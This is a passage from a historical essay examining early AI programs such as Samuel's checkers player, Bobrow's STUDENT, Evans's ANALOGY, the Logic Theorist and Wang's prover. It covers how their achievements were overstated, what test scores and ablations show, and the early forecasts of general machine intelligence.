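Writers soon described Nealey and the result in stronger terms. In 1965, Dreyfus repeated the claim that the program had beaten "a former Connecticut checkers champion," even though he was writing to deflate exaggerated claims about AI. He criticized the chess programs at length but accepted the checkers story, and considered the early work on games perhaps the most impressive in the field.

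Others generalized from a win over one player to all players. Schaeffer collected several examples. A 1975 article in *Science News* said that computers could play checkers by looking ahead to the end of the game. In 1979 the magazine *Omni* reported that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier, and a book on the brain claimed that an improved version of Samuel's program was beating champions. By then the program's losses to Hellman had been in print for more than a decade.

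The story also affected research. In 1992, Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down his request to study AI using checkers. "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" the official replied. The University of Alberta announced the actual solution in April 2007.

### Samuel's own assessment

Samuel was usually more careful than the people who wrote about him. In 1959 he claimed that the learning principles he had tested would apply to many other situations, but he also warned that he had not run enough games to show that the learning was completely stable or that it would find the best weights. He said only that using such methods in practice "may eventually be economically feasible."

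Samuel wrote in the abstract of his 1967 paper that the program still could not outplay masters. He reported much better search and a new way to combine features, but the goal of having the program generate its own features was as far off as it had seemed in 1959. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (1977), he discussed two games between his program and a newer one from Duke University. He wrote that neither program could yet beat the best human players. He still believed that a program would need some form of machine learning to beat everyone.

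Samuel gave his harshest verdict in a draft epilogue to the two papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983). He had hoped that the 1967 method would become vastly better with more training, but it never did. Even players below master level found the program's weaknesses and led it into positions that it played very badly. He now thought it a serious omission that the program had never had access to the reasons behind the experts' moves. He wrote that the program had improved, but that this was "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the learning method had much merit.

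## Programs that answered test questions: STUDENT and ANALOGY

A single win over one opponent misled people about how well Samuel's program played. School and college tests seem to be a better measure, because many people's scores on them are on record. In the early 1960s, two doctoral students at MIT wrote programs to answer the kinds of questions found on such tests. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra story problems, and Thomas Evans's ANALOGY chose the figure that completes a visual puzzle.

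### How STUDENT turned English into equations

STUDENT translated a story problem into equations and then solved them. The translation used very little grammar. Bobrow gave the program a list of operator words, such as "plus," "times," "percent" and "of," which usually stand for an arithmetic operation. The program split sentences at these words and treated each remaining phrase as a variable.

One problem in Bobrow's thesis is about a man named Tom, whose customers number twice the square of 20 percent of his advertisements. Tom runs 45 advertisements, and the question is how many customers he gets. The program worked through it like this:

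1. It made some fixed replacements. "Twice" became "2 times," and "square of" became "square."
2. It broke the text into simple sentences. Bobrow had typed the problem as one long sentence of the form "If …, and …, what is …?" This gave two statements and a question.
3. It turned "is" into an equals sign. The statement about customers now had "the number of customers Tom gets" on one side and a calculation on the other.
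4. It looked for operator words in a fixed order of priority. "Percent" came first and changed 20 into 0.2. After a number like 0.2, "of" meant multiplication. After the word "number" it did not, so "number of advertisements he runs" stayed in one piece as a variable.
5. It solved the equations.

In ordinary notation, the equations were:

customers = 2 × (0.2 × advertisements)²

advertisements = 45

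Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162, which is the answer the program printed.

STUDENT had no information about customers or advertisements. It treated a variable as only a string of words, so it would still have reached 162 if the problem had used other nouns.

Sentences without "is" needed extra patterns. In one pattern, a verb comes before "as many" and again later, as in "Tom has twice as many fish as Mary has guppies." The program turned this sentence into an equation setting the number of fish Tom has equal to twice the number of guppies Mary has. Given that Mary has three guppies, it answered that Tom has six fish.

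### When two phrases name the same thing

STUDENT treated two phrases as the same variable only if they matched word for word. It therefore took "the pile's volume" and "the volume of the pile" to be different unknowns, though a person would hardly notice the change in wording. One reworded phrase could leave the program with more unknowns than equations.

Bobrow allowed two exceptions, which the program tried when it could not solve the equations. A phrase with a pronoun could match one with a noun in the same place, so "the number of guns they have" could match "the number of guns the Russians have." A short phrase could also match an earlier, longer phrase that contained it, so "the length" could stand for "the length of the rectangle."

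These rules missed many paraphrases and sometimes treated different things as the same. Charniak (1968), in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems*, gave the pile as an example of a missed paraphrase and noted that the program could also equate "street" with "street light." Bobrow wrote that STUDENT would never connect "successful candidates" with "students who passed the admissions test," because it had no information about the real world. Someone had to supply the fact that the first phrase sometimes means the second.

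STUDENT had a small store of general facts, typed in beforehand. Bobrow showed how it used them with a problem about a car that goes 15 miles on a gallon of gas. The task is to find how many gallons the car uses on the 250-mile trip between Boston and New York. The problem does not give the relation between these quantities, so the program looked up stored equations under the first word of each variable, ignoring "number of". It found one equation that set distance equal to speed times time and another that set distance equal to gas consumption times gallons used. Only the second was relevant. The program matched the short phrases in that equation to the longer ones in the problem and answered 16.66 gallons.

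STUDENT appeared to use common sense here, bringing in a fact from outside the problem and ignoring one that didn't help, but it didn't check that the trip and the distance were between the same two places. Charniak pointed out that it would still answer 16.66 gallons if the question asked about a trip between Paris and Peking. The stored phrase "number of gallons of gas used" fits inside the longer phrase whichever cities follow it.

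If the stored facts were not enough to solve a problem, STUDENT prompted the user for more information. In one problem, a ship has a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000 tons, and the question is how much its cargo weighs. STUDENT printed a list of its variables and prompted the user for any other relationships among them. The user typed that the weight of the cargo is the difference between the gross and net weights. The program then had only to subtract to get the answer, 5,000 tons.

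### Bobrow's definition of understanding

Bobrow counted a program as understanding a subset of English if it accepted sentences from that subset and answered questions based on them. This definition is easy to check, but it sets a low standard. STUDENT could accept the question about Paris and Peking and answer it from numbers in the input, so it would count as understanding the question. A student who gave the same answer would lose the mark, and the teacher would probably doubt that the student had understood the question.

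Bobrow treated understanding as a matter of degree. He compared programs by the grammar they accepted, the relationships they could represent and the conclusions they could draw. He had a good case for STUDENT on grammar. The other question-answering programs he reviewed analyzed their input one sentence at a time, while STUDENT could use one sentence to interpret another, as it did with pronouns and shortened phrases.

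### Where STUDENT failed

Operator words caused some strange errors in STUDENT. In "the number of times I went to the movies," the program took "times" as a multiplication sign and read the phrase as the product of two variables, "number of" and "I went to the movies." It also read "2 of the boys who passed" as 2 multiplied by "the boys who passed."

Punctuation also caused errors. STUDENT always split a sentence at a comma followed by "and," so it divided "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears" into "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas" and "4 pears." Bobrow thought he could fix the error about the boys with a simple check on the number before "of," but he expected the list of fruit to require a much more sophisticated grammar.

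Other limits arose because STUDENT stored information as equations. Apart from one special construction, each simple sentence had to produce exactly one equation. Charniak's counterexample was "A ship is traveling east," which tells a reader something useful but which STUDENT could not store because it contains no equation. Charniak also noted that the program could not handle dependent clauses, and that its task became easy after the translation because nearly all the equations were of the same simple kind.

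The equation solver also could not handle quadratic equations, and it failed on a standard textbook problem that asks how long two spigots take to fill a tub together if one alone takes an hour and the other takes two. The natural solution introduces the tub's size as an extra unknown that later cancels out, and the solver could not deal with such an unknown.

Bobrow wrote that STUDENT could not solve most of the story problems in standard texts as printed, though he could usually find a paraphrase that it could solve. Marvin Minsky, who supervised the thesis, later described the program in a Web of Stories interview as "fairly successful" at first-year high school algebra. That is fair if it counts the problems Bobrow reworded. But Bobrow knew which patterns the program accepted, and putting a problem into a manageable form is a large part of what an algebra class teaches.

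### How ANALOGY described a figure

In ANALOGY's puzzles, the solver sees three figures, A, B and C, and must choose which of five others is related to C as B is to A. A person first described each figure by hand, as a list of coordinates and curvatures on a square one unit wide, and the program worked from these descriptions rather than from the drawings. In one puzzle that Evans explained in detail, figure A has a dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle. The program received the dot as the point (0.4, 0.8) and the triangle as three straight lines joining (0.3, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.7). Evans believed that a fairly simple program could have produced these descriptions from a scanner.

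The first half of ANALOGY split each figure into objects and worked out how they were arranged. To test whether the rectangle was inside the triangle, it drew a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the square and counted how many times the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant the rectangle was inside. It used similar tests to check whether one object was above another or to its left. It also checked whether rotating, resizing or flipping one object would turn it into another.

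If a triangle and a rectangle overlapped in figure A, ANALOGY could separate them if the same two shapes appeared apart in figure B. Without such a clue, it could not determine which parts a person would see. Evans suggested making the program prefer symmetrical parts, but he had not implemented this.

The program was too large to fit in the computer's memory at once. The first half therefore punched its results onto cards, usually 15 to 20, and the second half read the cards and looked for the answer.

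### Weakening a rule until it fits

In figure B of the same puzzle, the dot has gone and the rectangle stands to the left of the triangle. The second half of ANALOGY matched the parts of A with the parts of B and wrote a rule for the change. Put into English, the rule was:

- Remove the dot, which is above the rectangle and the triangle.
- Move the rectangle from inside the triangle to its left, without changing its size.
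- Keep the triangle as it is.

Figure C has a dot above a large shape with a Z inside it. The rule does not fit, because C contains neither a rectangle nor a triangle. The program therefore weakened the rule separately for each possible answer. It paired the parts of A with the parts of C and deleted every detail of the rule that was not also true of the change from C to that answer. The table shows the result for each answer.

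| Answer | What the figure shows | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dot, the large shape and the Z, arranged as in C | Rejected, because nothing has been removed |
| 2 | The Z to the left of the large shape | Loses only the mention of a rectangle and a triangle |
| 3 | The Z still inside the large shape | Also loses the move to the left |
| 4 | The dot above the large shape | Loses nearly everything about which part goes and where the others are |
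| 5 | The Z alone | Rejected, because two parts have been removed |

Each of the three surviving answers allowed two ways of pairing the parts, which made six weakened rules. Any of them would justify some answer. "Remove one part and keep two" fits answers 2, 3 and 4 equally well, but it contains very little detail. The program scored each rule by how much detail it had kept and chose the answer whose rule scored highest. Here that was answer 2, which everyone Evans had asked also chose. If there was a tie, the method failed and the program tried something else.

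One of the fallback methods swapped relations, for example by replacing "above" with "left." This let ANALOGY solve a puzzle in which A changes vertically and C must change horizontally.

The available answers affected which rule ANALOGY used. In another puzzle, the program picked a large circle, using a rule that removed the inner of two objects. When Evans replaced the circle with a large square and ran the puzzle again, the program picked the square, using a rule that removed the outer object and enlarged the inner one. The second run shows that the program was not tied to one rule for each pair of figures. People can be flexible in the same way.

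ANALOGY depended on multiple choice because it never worked out what the answer should look like before it examined the options. Bundy's (1979) reconstruction of the program, in *Evan's Geometric Analogy Program*, instead applies the rule to C, produces a description of the answer and then looks for a match among the choices.

### Was ANALOGY as good as a tenth grader?

Evans's 1964 paper shows nine of ANALOGY's runs, including the one with the altered circle. The program chose a sensible answer in eight of them. In the other, it picked figure 3, while most people preferred figure 5, and Evans did not explain the failure. These runs cannot provide a success rate, because they were picked for the paper and Evans did not report how many puzzles the program tried or what share it solved.

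Any comparison between ANALOGY and high school students depends on an estimate, because the program had not taken a complete test. Most of the puzzles came from tests published by the American Council on Education, which had 30 questions of this type. Among college-preparatory students, the median score was 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth. Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve between 15 and 20.

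A typical tenth grader presumably scored between 17 and 20, so Evans's estimate is consistent with tenth-grade performance, but it fits a below-average ninth grader or an average twelfth grader equally well, because his range is five questions wide and the four grades differ by only three. If he was right, though, the program scored well above the six or so correct answers that guessing among five choices would give.

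Evans also predicted that improvements he had planned but not yet made would raise ANALOGY's score to perhaps 25, well above that of the median twelfth grader.

### What Bobrow and Evans supplied

Neither STUDENT nor ANALOGY looked up stored answers, and people other than the designers had written most of the test puzzles and textbook problems. But the designers had done much of the work before either program started.

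| | STUDENT | ANALOGY |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Algebra problems, which have a known method of solution | Puzzles with five answers to choose from |
| Input | Problems typed in English, often after rewording | Figures described by hand as coordinates |
| Representation | Equations | Objects and relations such as "inside," "above" and "left" |
| Rules | Operator words, sentence patterns and a method for solving equations | Tests for each relation, allowed changes of shape, and a score for the strength of a rule |
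| Extra help | Formulas, unit conversions, idioms and special rules for age problems | Substitutions to try when the main method failed |

The sentence patterns in STUDENT came from close study of algebra word problems. *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report by Minsky, Shannon and colleagues, describes a hand analysis of eighty such problems, done while the group was still writing the first pieces of the program. This was sensible engineering, but some of the credit for STUDENT's success at translating problems belongs to the people who had worked out how they are usually phrased.

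Evans similarly gave ANALOGY a short list of relations that he had reason to think would matter, whereas people can notice almost anything about a drawing, including features that have nothing to do with the puzzle. He also tried to match human judgment with his scoring method, which he called crude but found to approximate people's opinions of the best rule rather well.

### What a test score means for a program

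One of Bobrow's age problems shows that directly comparing STUDENT with a person can be misleading. Mary is 24, and she is twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now. How old is Ann? Bobrow reports that a graduate student took more than five minutes to solve this, and STUDENT took less than one.

The problem is hard because it ties two times together in one sentence. Bobrow had given the program a rule for exactly this construction. It replaced "was when" with "was *K* years ago" and started a new sentence about the same moment, where *K* is an extra unknown. The equations are then easy to write:

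24 − *K* = Ann's age now

24 = 2 × (Ann's age now − *K*)

The equations give *K* = 6, so Ann is 18. Once the graduate student knew the trick, he could set them up much faster too. The comparison therefore reflects knowledge of the trick more than skill at algebra.

Sentences that are hard for people could therefore be easy for STUDENT, and the reverse was also true. No algebra teacher would test whether students understand "the number of times I went to the movies," because they all do. A test designed to distinguish between people leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognizing a paraphrase or seeing that a drawing contains a triangle. STUDENT and ANALOGY lacked these abilities, or someone had to supply them, but a program can get a respectable score on such a test without them.

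Puzzles that are difficult for people may be simple for a computer. *Machine generation of geometric analogy problems* (1978) examined this for tests like the one Evans used. Most of the problems were rather simple computationally, since a limited set of building blocks was enough to represent many of them and to generate new ones.

A program's score would tell us more if the program solved the puzzles the way people do. Evans expected that most people, asked to explain their reasoning on a typical puzzle, would give an account close to ANALOGY's. That was a reasonable guess, but he offered no experiment to support it. Rumelhart (1973) complained in *A model for analogical reasoning* that nearly all work on analogy had consisted of complex programs, including Evans's, without systematic comparisons with how people behave.

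Small changes to a question can reveal more about a program than its total score. When Evans replaced the circle with a square, ANALOGY found another rule that worked. Charniak considered replacing Boston and New York with Paris and Peking in a question for STUDENT, which would clearly have given the same answer. Both programs' original answers were correct, so a test score would have counted them equally.

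## Tests with parts removed and with rival methods

Putting Paris and Peking into a question for STUDENT tests how the program handles a changed question. To find out why a program succeeds, researchers have to change the program. They can run it with one part removed (an ablation) or give the same problems to a program that works differently. The theorem provers and the checkers player provide examples of both.

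### The Logic Theorist against blind enumeration

Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the Logic Theorist with a procedure that uses no heuristics, which they called the British Museum algorithm. It starts from the axioms, writes down everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows in two, and continues until it reaches the theorem. They estimated that it would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. The Logic Theorist took about 12 minutes, so it was at least tens of millions of times faster on this theorem.

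The program also depended on the theorems in its memory. Using the same methods without those theorems, it failed to prove theorem 2.12.

The effect of the similarity test is harder to predict, because switching it off lets the program find matches the test would have hidden but also slows it down. The test is worth having only if the time it saves leads to more proofs than the program misses because of it.

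### Hao Wang's prover

Hao Wang wrote his rival program at IBM in the summer of 1958 and described it in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). It keeps a left list and a right list of statements, which together represent the claim that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. The program removes one logical word at a time, following a fixed rule for each word, until only single letters remain. The claim then always holds if some letter appears in both lists.

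For theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p," the steps are:

1. Put "not-(p or q)" on the left and "not-p" on the right.
2. To remove a "not," move the rest of the statement to the other list. The left list is now empty, and the right list contains "not-p" and "p or q."
3. Do the same with "not-p." Now p is on the left, and "p or q" is on the right.
4. On the right, "p or q" makes the same claim as p and q listed separately, so split it.
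5. The letter p is now in both lists, which completes the proof.

Some rules produce two claims, and the program has to check both. For example, if "p or q" is on the left, the program checks the case where p is true and the case where q is true. Every step removes a logical word, so the process always ends. If no letter appears in both lists of a final claim, the original statement is not a theorem, and the letters give a counterexample.

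The Logic Theorist had a much more open-ended problem. To prove B by detachment, it had to find some A for which both A and "A implies B" were provable, and the rules of logic put no limit on how long or complicated A could be. Wang's program never has to guess a formula in this way, because its rules only produce pieces of the statement it started with.

| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
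| Computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 |
| First 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in about 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Failed after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |
| Earlier theorems | Stored and reused | Not used |

Wang's program spent most of its five minutes reading cards and printing, and less than half a minute computing. It then proved all of the roughly 220 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, including less than three minutes of computing. It proved each one from scratch, so the order of the theorems made no difference.

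The times come from different computers, so they reflect differences in hardware as well as method. But a faster machine would not have closed the whole gap, since at least one of the 52 theorems could not be proved with the Logic Theorist's methods.

Wang's method had its own combinatorial explosion. The proof of a statement with *k* logical words can run to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 lines. One statement with 13 occurrences of "if and only if" needed about 16,000 lines, and the machine took nearly half an hour just to get the answer. That statement contains only three different letters, so its truth table has eight rows. Wang acknowledged that much faster tests existed for long statements of this kind. He had chosen a method that would also produce a proof and extend to more advanced logic.

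### What Wang's result did to the case for heuristics

The Logic Theorist's proofs seemed to show the power of heuristics because the alternative appeared to be thousands of years of enumeration. Wang showed that a plain algorithm was a much better alternative. If a plain algorithm does a task better than a program that uses heuristics, the program's success at that task is weak evidence that heuristics are powerful, and even weaker evidence that they are the route to general intelligence.

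Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair because the two programs worked so differently. He still thought it revealed "a fundamental inadequacy in their approach," and he objected to arguing for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. His objection is hard to answer because beating blind enumeration shows that a heuristic is better than nothing, which is a low standard when logicians already had good procedures.

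Newell and Simon answered that they wanted to study heuristic problem solving, not to prove theorems as fast as possible. Their 1957 report with Shaw was subtitled "A Case Study in Heuristics." They had also considered truth tables and set them aside, because a truth table does not give a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. This is a good reply to the complaint that their program was slow. But to show how far heuristics will go, they would need a task that has no known efficient algorithm.

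Wang similarly thought that comparisons of this kind should wait for problems with no general algorithm, or no efficient one. His examples were number theory and full predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic. No procedure can decide every statement in predicate logic, and a search for a proof may go on forever.

Wang's own work on predicate logic brought him back toward heuristics. To prove one theorem, his program had to choose among 27 ways of filling in three variables, and it tried them one by one. He noticed that it could go straight to the combinations that made the two sides match, and called this a simple strategy. He expected more advanced mathematics to require strategies for choosing what to try.

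The later chapters of *Principia* would not have been a fair test of heuristics either. Wang was surprised to find that every theorem in its chapters on predicate logic belonged to a part of the subject that a fairly simple procedure can decide. The theorems look difficult to most readers, but they were easier for a machine than anyone had realized.

Dreyfus cited Wang's prover in 1965, calling it the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving and noting that it used no heuristics. Its success without them counts against Newell and Simon's account of problem solving, but not against what machines can achieve. Wang thought that his approach could lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems before long.

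### How much the diagram could save

Gelernter's diagram let the geometry machine drop subgoals that were false in the figure. A simple count suggests how much this helped. Suppose a figure has six points, no three on a line, and the program has to prove two segments equal by finding congruent triangles. Each segment is a side of four triangles, one for each remaining point, and the two segments can match in either direction. That makes 4 × 4 × 2, or 32, possible congruences to try.

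If only two of the 32 are true in the diagram, the program can drop the other 30 at once. Over three such steps, the program would have 32³, or 32,768, paths to consider without the diagram and eight with it. These numbers are only an illustration, since real figures have points that lie on the same line and the program had other ways to prove segments equal. But they show how a person could make an impractical search easy by supplying one drawing.

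A fair test would give any rival method the same diagram as the geometry machine. Otherwise, the comparison could not separate the quality of the program's search from the benefit of having the diagram.

### What improved the checkers player

The cleanest ablation in Samuel's work involves alpha-beta pruning. Forced captures reduced the average number of choices in checkers from about eight to about six. Samuel reported in 1967 that pruning brought the effective number down to about four, and to 2.6 when the program also examined the most promising moves first. In a search ten moves deep, six choices per move give about 60 million paths. Pruning reduces that to about a million, and adding move ordering reduces it to about 14,000.

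Samuel also tried riskier kinds of pruning, which discarded moves that looked unpromising. He found it very hard to measure how they affected the quality of play. Checkers experts told him that the program still looked at too many moves, but whenever he made it more selective, it occasionally played conspicuously badly.

Samuel's two learning methods had opposite strengths. Rote learning improved slowly but steadily and was strongest in the opening and endgame. Generalization learning improved faster and was surprisingly good in the middle game, but poor in the opening and endgame. It also soon stopped improving, which he attributed to the limits of the list of features that people had given it.

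He also varied the number of features in the weighted sum. Five were clearly too few. Going from 10 to 15 made a barely noticeable difference, and he found no evidence that more than 20 helped. Extra features sometimes seemed to do harm, because many weak ones could together outweigh a strong one.

Samuel tested this on the rematch with Robert Nealey, in which the program had used 15 features. A checkers analyst picked out its six worst moves, and Samuel had the program choose again in those positions. With 20 features it did no better, but with 10 it did distinctly better in two of the six. This is weak evidence for using fewer features, because the positions were chosen for the 15-feature version's mistakes. As Samuel pointed out, the 10-feature version might have made worse mistakes elsewhere.

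### Signature tables against weighted sums

A more basic weakness of weighted sums is that they treat each feature separately. Suppose that guarding the back row and holding the center are valuable only together. A weighted sum then has to give each feature a weight of zero, so it values the combination at zero too.

Samuel's 1967 program replaced the sum with signature tables, based on a scheme by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. A signature table has an entry for every combination of values that a group of features can take. If each of five features can favor one side, favor the other or be even, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The program set the entries using master games, giving a combination a high value if it tended to appear after moves that masters chose and a low value if it tended to appear after moves they did not choose.

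A single table for all 24 features, with three values each, would be impossibly large, at about 282 billion entries. Samuel therefore divided the features into six groups of four, with a table for each group. The results went into two further tables, whose results went into a final table that gave the score.

Samuel judged the signature tables much better than the weighted sum and stopped working on the sum. Both could learn from the same library of master games, so this is a reasonably direct comparison of two ways to combine features. It suggests that combinations of features contained information that the sum missed. But people still chose the features and decided which ones to group together. Samuel tried to guide the grouping by measuring how the features depended on one another, but the results were inconclusive.

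Learning from master games was itself a large change. It let the program study 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play. Samuel acknowledged that the effects of so many changes were hard to separate, because the parts of the program affected one another and he could not alter one while keeping the rest the same. He called a definitive set of experiments "virtually impossible of attainment."

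### Problems the designers had not prepared for

Samuel could not have learned how general his program was from even a perfect set of ablations. An ablation changes the program but keeps the task the same, so it can show only what caused the success on that task. Alpha-beta pruning makes a search of checkers moves thousands of times faster when the moves are well ordered, but we can't infer from this whether the program's learning method would work in a field where nobody has drawn up a list of features.

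To test generality, researchers would have to keep the program the same and change the task. This was the most important test missing for the five programs. Someone other than the designers would choose new problems after the program was finished, and the designers could not adjust it before the test. Bar-Hillel discussed a small version of this test, in which a chess program must play without its book.

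Wang's work shows how easily test problems can end up shaping the program they are meant to test. His program for predicate logic, as first written, proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the next part of *Principia*. Wang found that 12 of the 19 failures came from defects he could easily correct, and he worked out three extra rules for the other seven. By November 1959 his improved program proved all 158 in about four minutes. This was sensible engineering, and he could show mathematically which kinds of statement his methods covered. But because he had used the failures to improve the program, the original score of 139 is a better guide than the perfect score to how it would do on theorems he had not seen.

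Wang also tried a closely related task, having a machine find interesting theorems. He wrote another program that formed statements in propositional logic, tested them and left out some obviously trivial ones. It could test about 14,000 statements an hour, and about one in 14 was a theorem. After a few hours it had printed so many theorems that Wang did not try to analyze them. The machine could prove theorems far faster than any logician, but it had almost no method for picking out the interesting ones.

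## How researchers read the programs as steps toward general intelligence

In the opening of their 1957 paper on the Logic Theorist, which Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Newell, Shaw and Simon said they had devised the program to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems. Their examples were proving theorems, discovering scientific laws from data, playing chess and understanding English prose. The program only proved theorems, but anyone who shared their aim could read its proof of a theorem from *Principia* as a small result about all four.

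### The forecasts of 1957

On November 14, 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. People usually credit the forecasts in the talk to him alone, but Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the published version, described the content as joint work. Simon told the audience that there were already machines that think, learn and create. His forecast that they would match the range of the human mind in a "visible future" had no date, but four others did. Within ten years, he said:

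- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them

Of the five programs, only the Logic Theorist and an early version of the checkers player existed at the time. The Logic Theorist is most relevant to the forecast about mathematics. It had proved 38 theorems, all chosen by people and already known to logicians. To discover an important new theorem, a program would also have to find a statement worth proving, and the Logic Theorist had no method for that. The forecast therefore depended much more on the continuum assumption than on the program's results.

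Simon and Newell had an argument for drawing broad conclusions from limited results. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that computers could now, at least in a limited area, solve problems for which there was no systematic and efficient algorithm. They thought this gave them the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving. They also claimed that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to people, because programmers could make any large, fast computer exhibit them. If the theory was right, success in one field was evidence about the others. This is a better argument than expecting one clever program to lead to another, but the Logic Theorist was a poor example for it because its problems did have an efficient algorithm, as Wang showed the following summer.

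The mathematician Richard Bellman objected almost at once, in a letter to the journal that had published the talk. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his view that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and set out to answer each charge. Newell had been more careful in 1955, when he suggested some mechanisms for a chess program but said they were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work.

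### "Only moderate extrapolation"

*The Processes of Creative Thinking*, a 1959 RAND report by Newell, Shaw and Simon, repeated the forecasts about mathematics and music. Based on their experience with logic and chess, they also predicted that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give them the extra problem-solving power they needed.

The three men had little experience with their chess program. Dreyfus pointed out that they had described it as "not yet fully debugged" and had said this limited what they could report about its behavior.

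They had more results from logic, but these gave little support for calling the extrapolation "moderate." Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves noticed that the Logic Theorist's running time rose sharply with each extra step in a proof, so a moderate increase in steps could require an enormous increase in machine time.

They could have replied that better heuristics would keep the time down. That was a reasonable hope, but they had no series of programs showing how quickly heuristics were improving, so they had no trend to extrapolate.

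### Gelernter's three years

Herbert Gelernter made a much shorter-term forecast. In a 1960 article that Dreyfus quotes, he recalled that the dominant opinion three years earlier had been that the geometry machine would not exist by the time he was writing. He wrote that "hardly an expert" would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years.

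Gelernter argued that because the doubters had been wrong about geometry, their doubts about the next step deserved less weight. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the step from school geometry to number theory was about as large as the one he had just taken.

There was a specific reason to expect number theory to be harder for such a program than geometry. The geometry machine saved most of its effort by dropping subgoals that were false in the diagram. A program for number theory could do something similar by trying small numbers. It would quickly reject the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, because 9 is not, but it would keep Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had checked the conjecture in a great many cases and still had no proof, so a statement could pass every such test and still be very hard to prove.

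The forecast was easy to check, except for the vague word "interesting." By 1965, Dreyfus considered it totally discredited.

### The continuum as its supporters stated it

Paul Armer, a computer scientist at RAND, proposed thinking of intelligence as a continuum. In his view, machines had made a start on it, and research, not arguments about the meaning of "thinking", would settle how far they could go. In *Computers and Thought*, Feigenbaum and Feldman adopted this idea and admitted that existing programs were at the low end of the continuum. But they saw no reason to suppose that machines would never reach the human level, because nobody had produced evidence, an argument or a theorem showing an insurmountable obstacle.

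This argument was a sound reply to people who said general machine intelligence was impossible, because they had made a strong claim and needed to support it. It is much weaker as support for a forecast. No theorem rules out a human living for 200 years, but that doesn't help anyone estimate when somebody will.

The word "continuum" also covers two ideas. One is that we can rank performances from worse to better, which is often true. The other is that the methods behind a low-ranking performance will also produce a high-ranking one. We can rank runners and airplanes by speed, for example, but the methods that make a runner faster don't produce an airplane. The forecasts depended on the second idea, and Feigenbaum and Feldman's argument supported neither.

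Seymour Papert later defended a more careful version. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), he complained that Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some computers could play to some degree. He wanted a finer classification of both computers and levels of play. Such a classification would let researchers measure progress while leaving open how far any particular method will go.

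### What Bobrow and Minsky made of the later programs

Bobrow made the most modest of the forecasts when he called STUDENT "a first step toward natural language communication with computers." His claim has no date, and its goal is communication in English rather than general intelligence. The word "step" is its weak point, because STUDENT relied on the fact that algebra problems can be turned into equations, and most of what people say to each other can't be.

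Minsky was bolder. In a *Science Journal* editorial that Dreyfus quotes, he wrote that computers had once sensed only a hole in a card but now recognized shapes on simple backgrounds. Programs had once merely added columns of figures, but now "they play games well, understand simple conversations, weigh many factors in decisions." He thought computers would soon rival people at analyzing their surroundings. Dreyfus also reports Minsky's prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

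The quoted passage names no programs. Of the five, Samuel's checkers player comes closest to the passage's games, and STUDENT to its conversations. But "understand simple conversations" suggests much more than STUDENT could do. It could translate certain algebra problems, often after Bobrow had reworded them, and ask for a missing fact.

By this time, the case for generality seemed stronger than in 1957 because researchers had added programs for visual puzzles and for algebra problems in English to those for logic, geometry and checkers. But each program still did one kind of task, and nobody had shown that the five could be combined. A collection of narrow programs is evidence of progress toward generality only if the programs can work together or a new program can reuse much of an old one.

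Minsky also went beyond the continuum assumption by suggesting that people might soon set machines to work on improving their own ability to solve problems. Beyond a certain threshold, this could lead to "a spiral of acceleration." None of the five programs offered much support for this idea. Samuel's came closest because it adjusted its own weights, but it could not invent new features for the weights to apply to.

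### Ashby and the proof that was not new

Some of the strongest claims about the programs came from people who had not worked on them. W. Ross Ashby, reviewing *Computers and Thought*, wrote that Gelernter's program had discovered a new proof of the isosceles triangle theorem that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. He thought this settled for good whether machines could come up with anything really new.

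Dreyfus found that the first announcement of the proof was attributed to Pappus. In 1965, he contrasted Ashby's excitement with the proof's "antiquity and triviality" and used the episode to show how far the field still was from the important theorem Simon had promised.

Papert replied that Dreyfus had cut a sentence from the middle of Ashby's passage. In it, Ashby called the proof ingenious and said it was simple enough to write in about three lines. He was praising the proof's simplicity, not claiming that the theorem was difficult. Papert was right about this, and when Dreyfus retold the story in 1972, he changed "triviality" to "simplicity."

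Papert also argued that Ashby was the wrong target because he had not taken part in the computer work. If researchers were overselling their progress, Papert reasoned, Dreyfus should have been able to quote Simon, Newell, Minsky or another leading figure. This part of the reply is less convincing, because Dreyfus had begun his paper with Simon's statement that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

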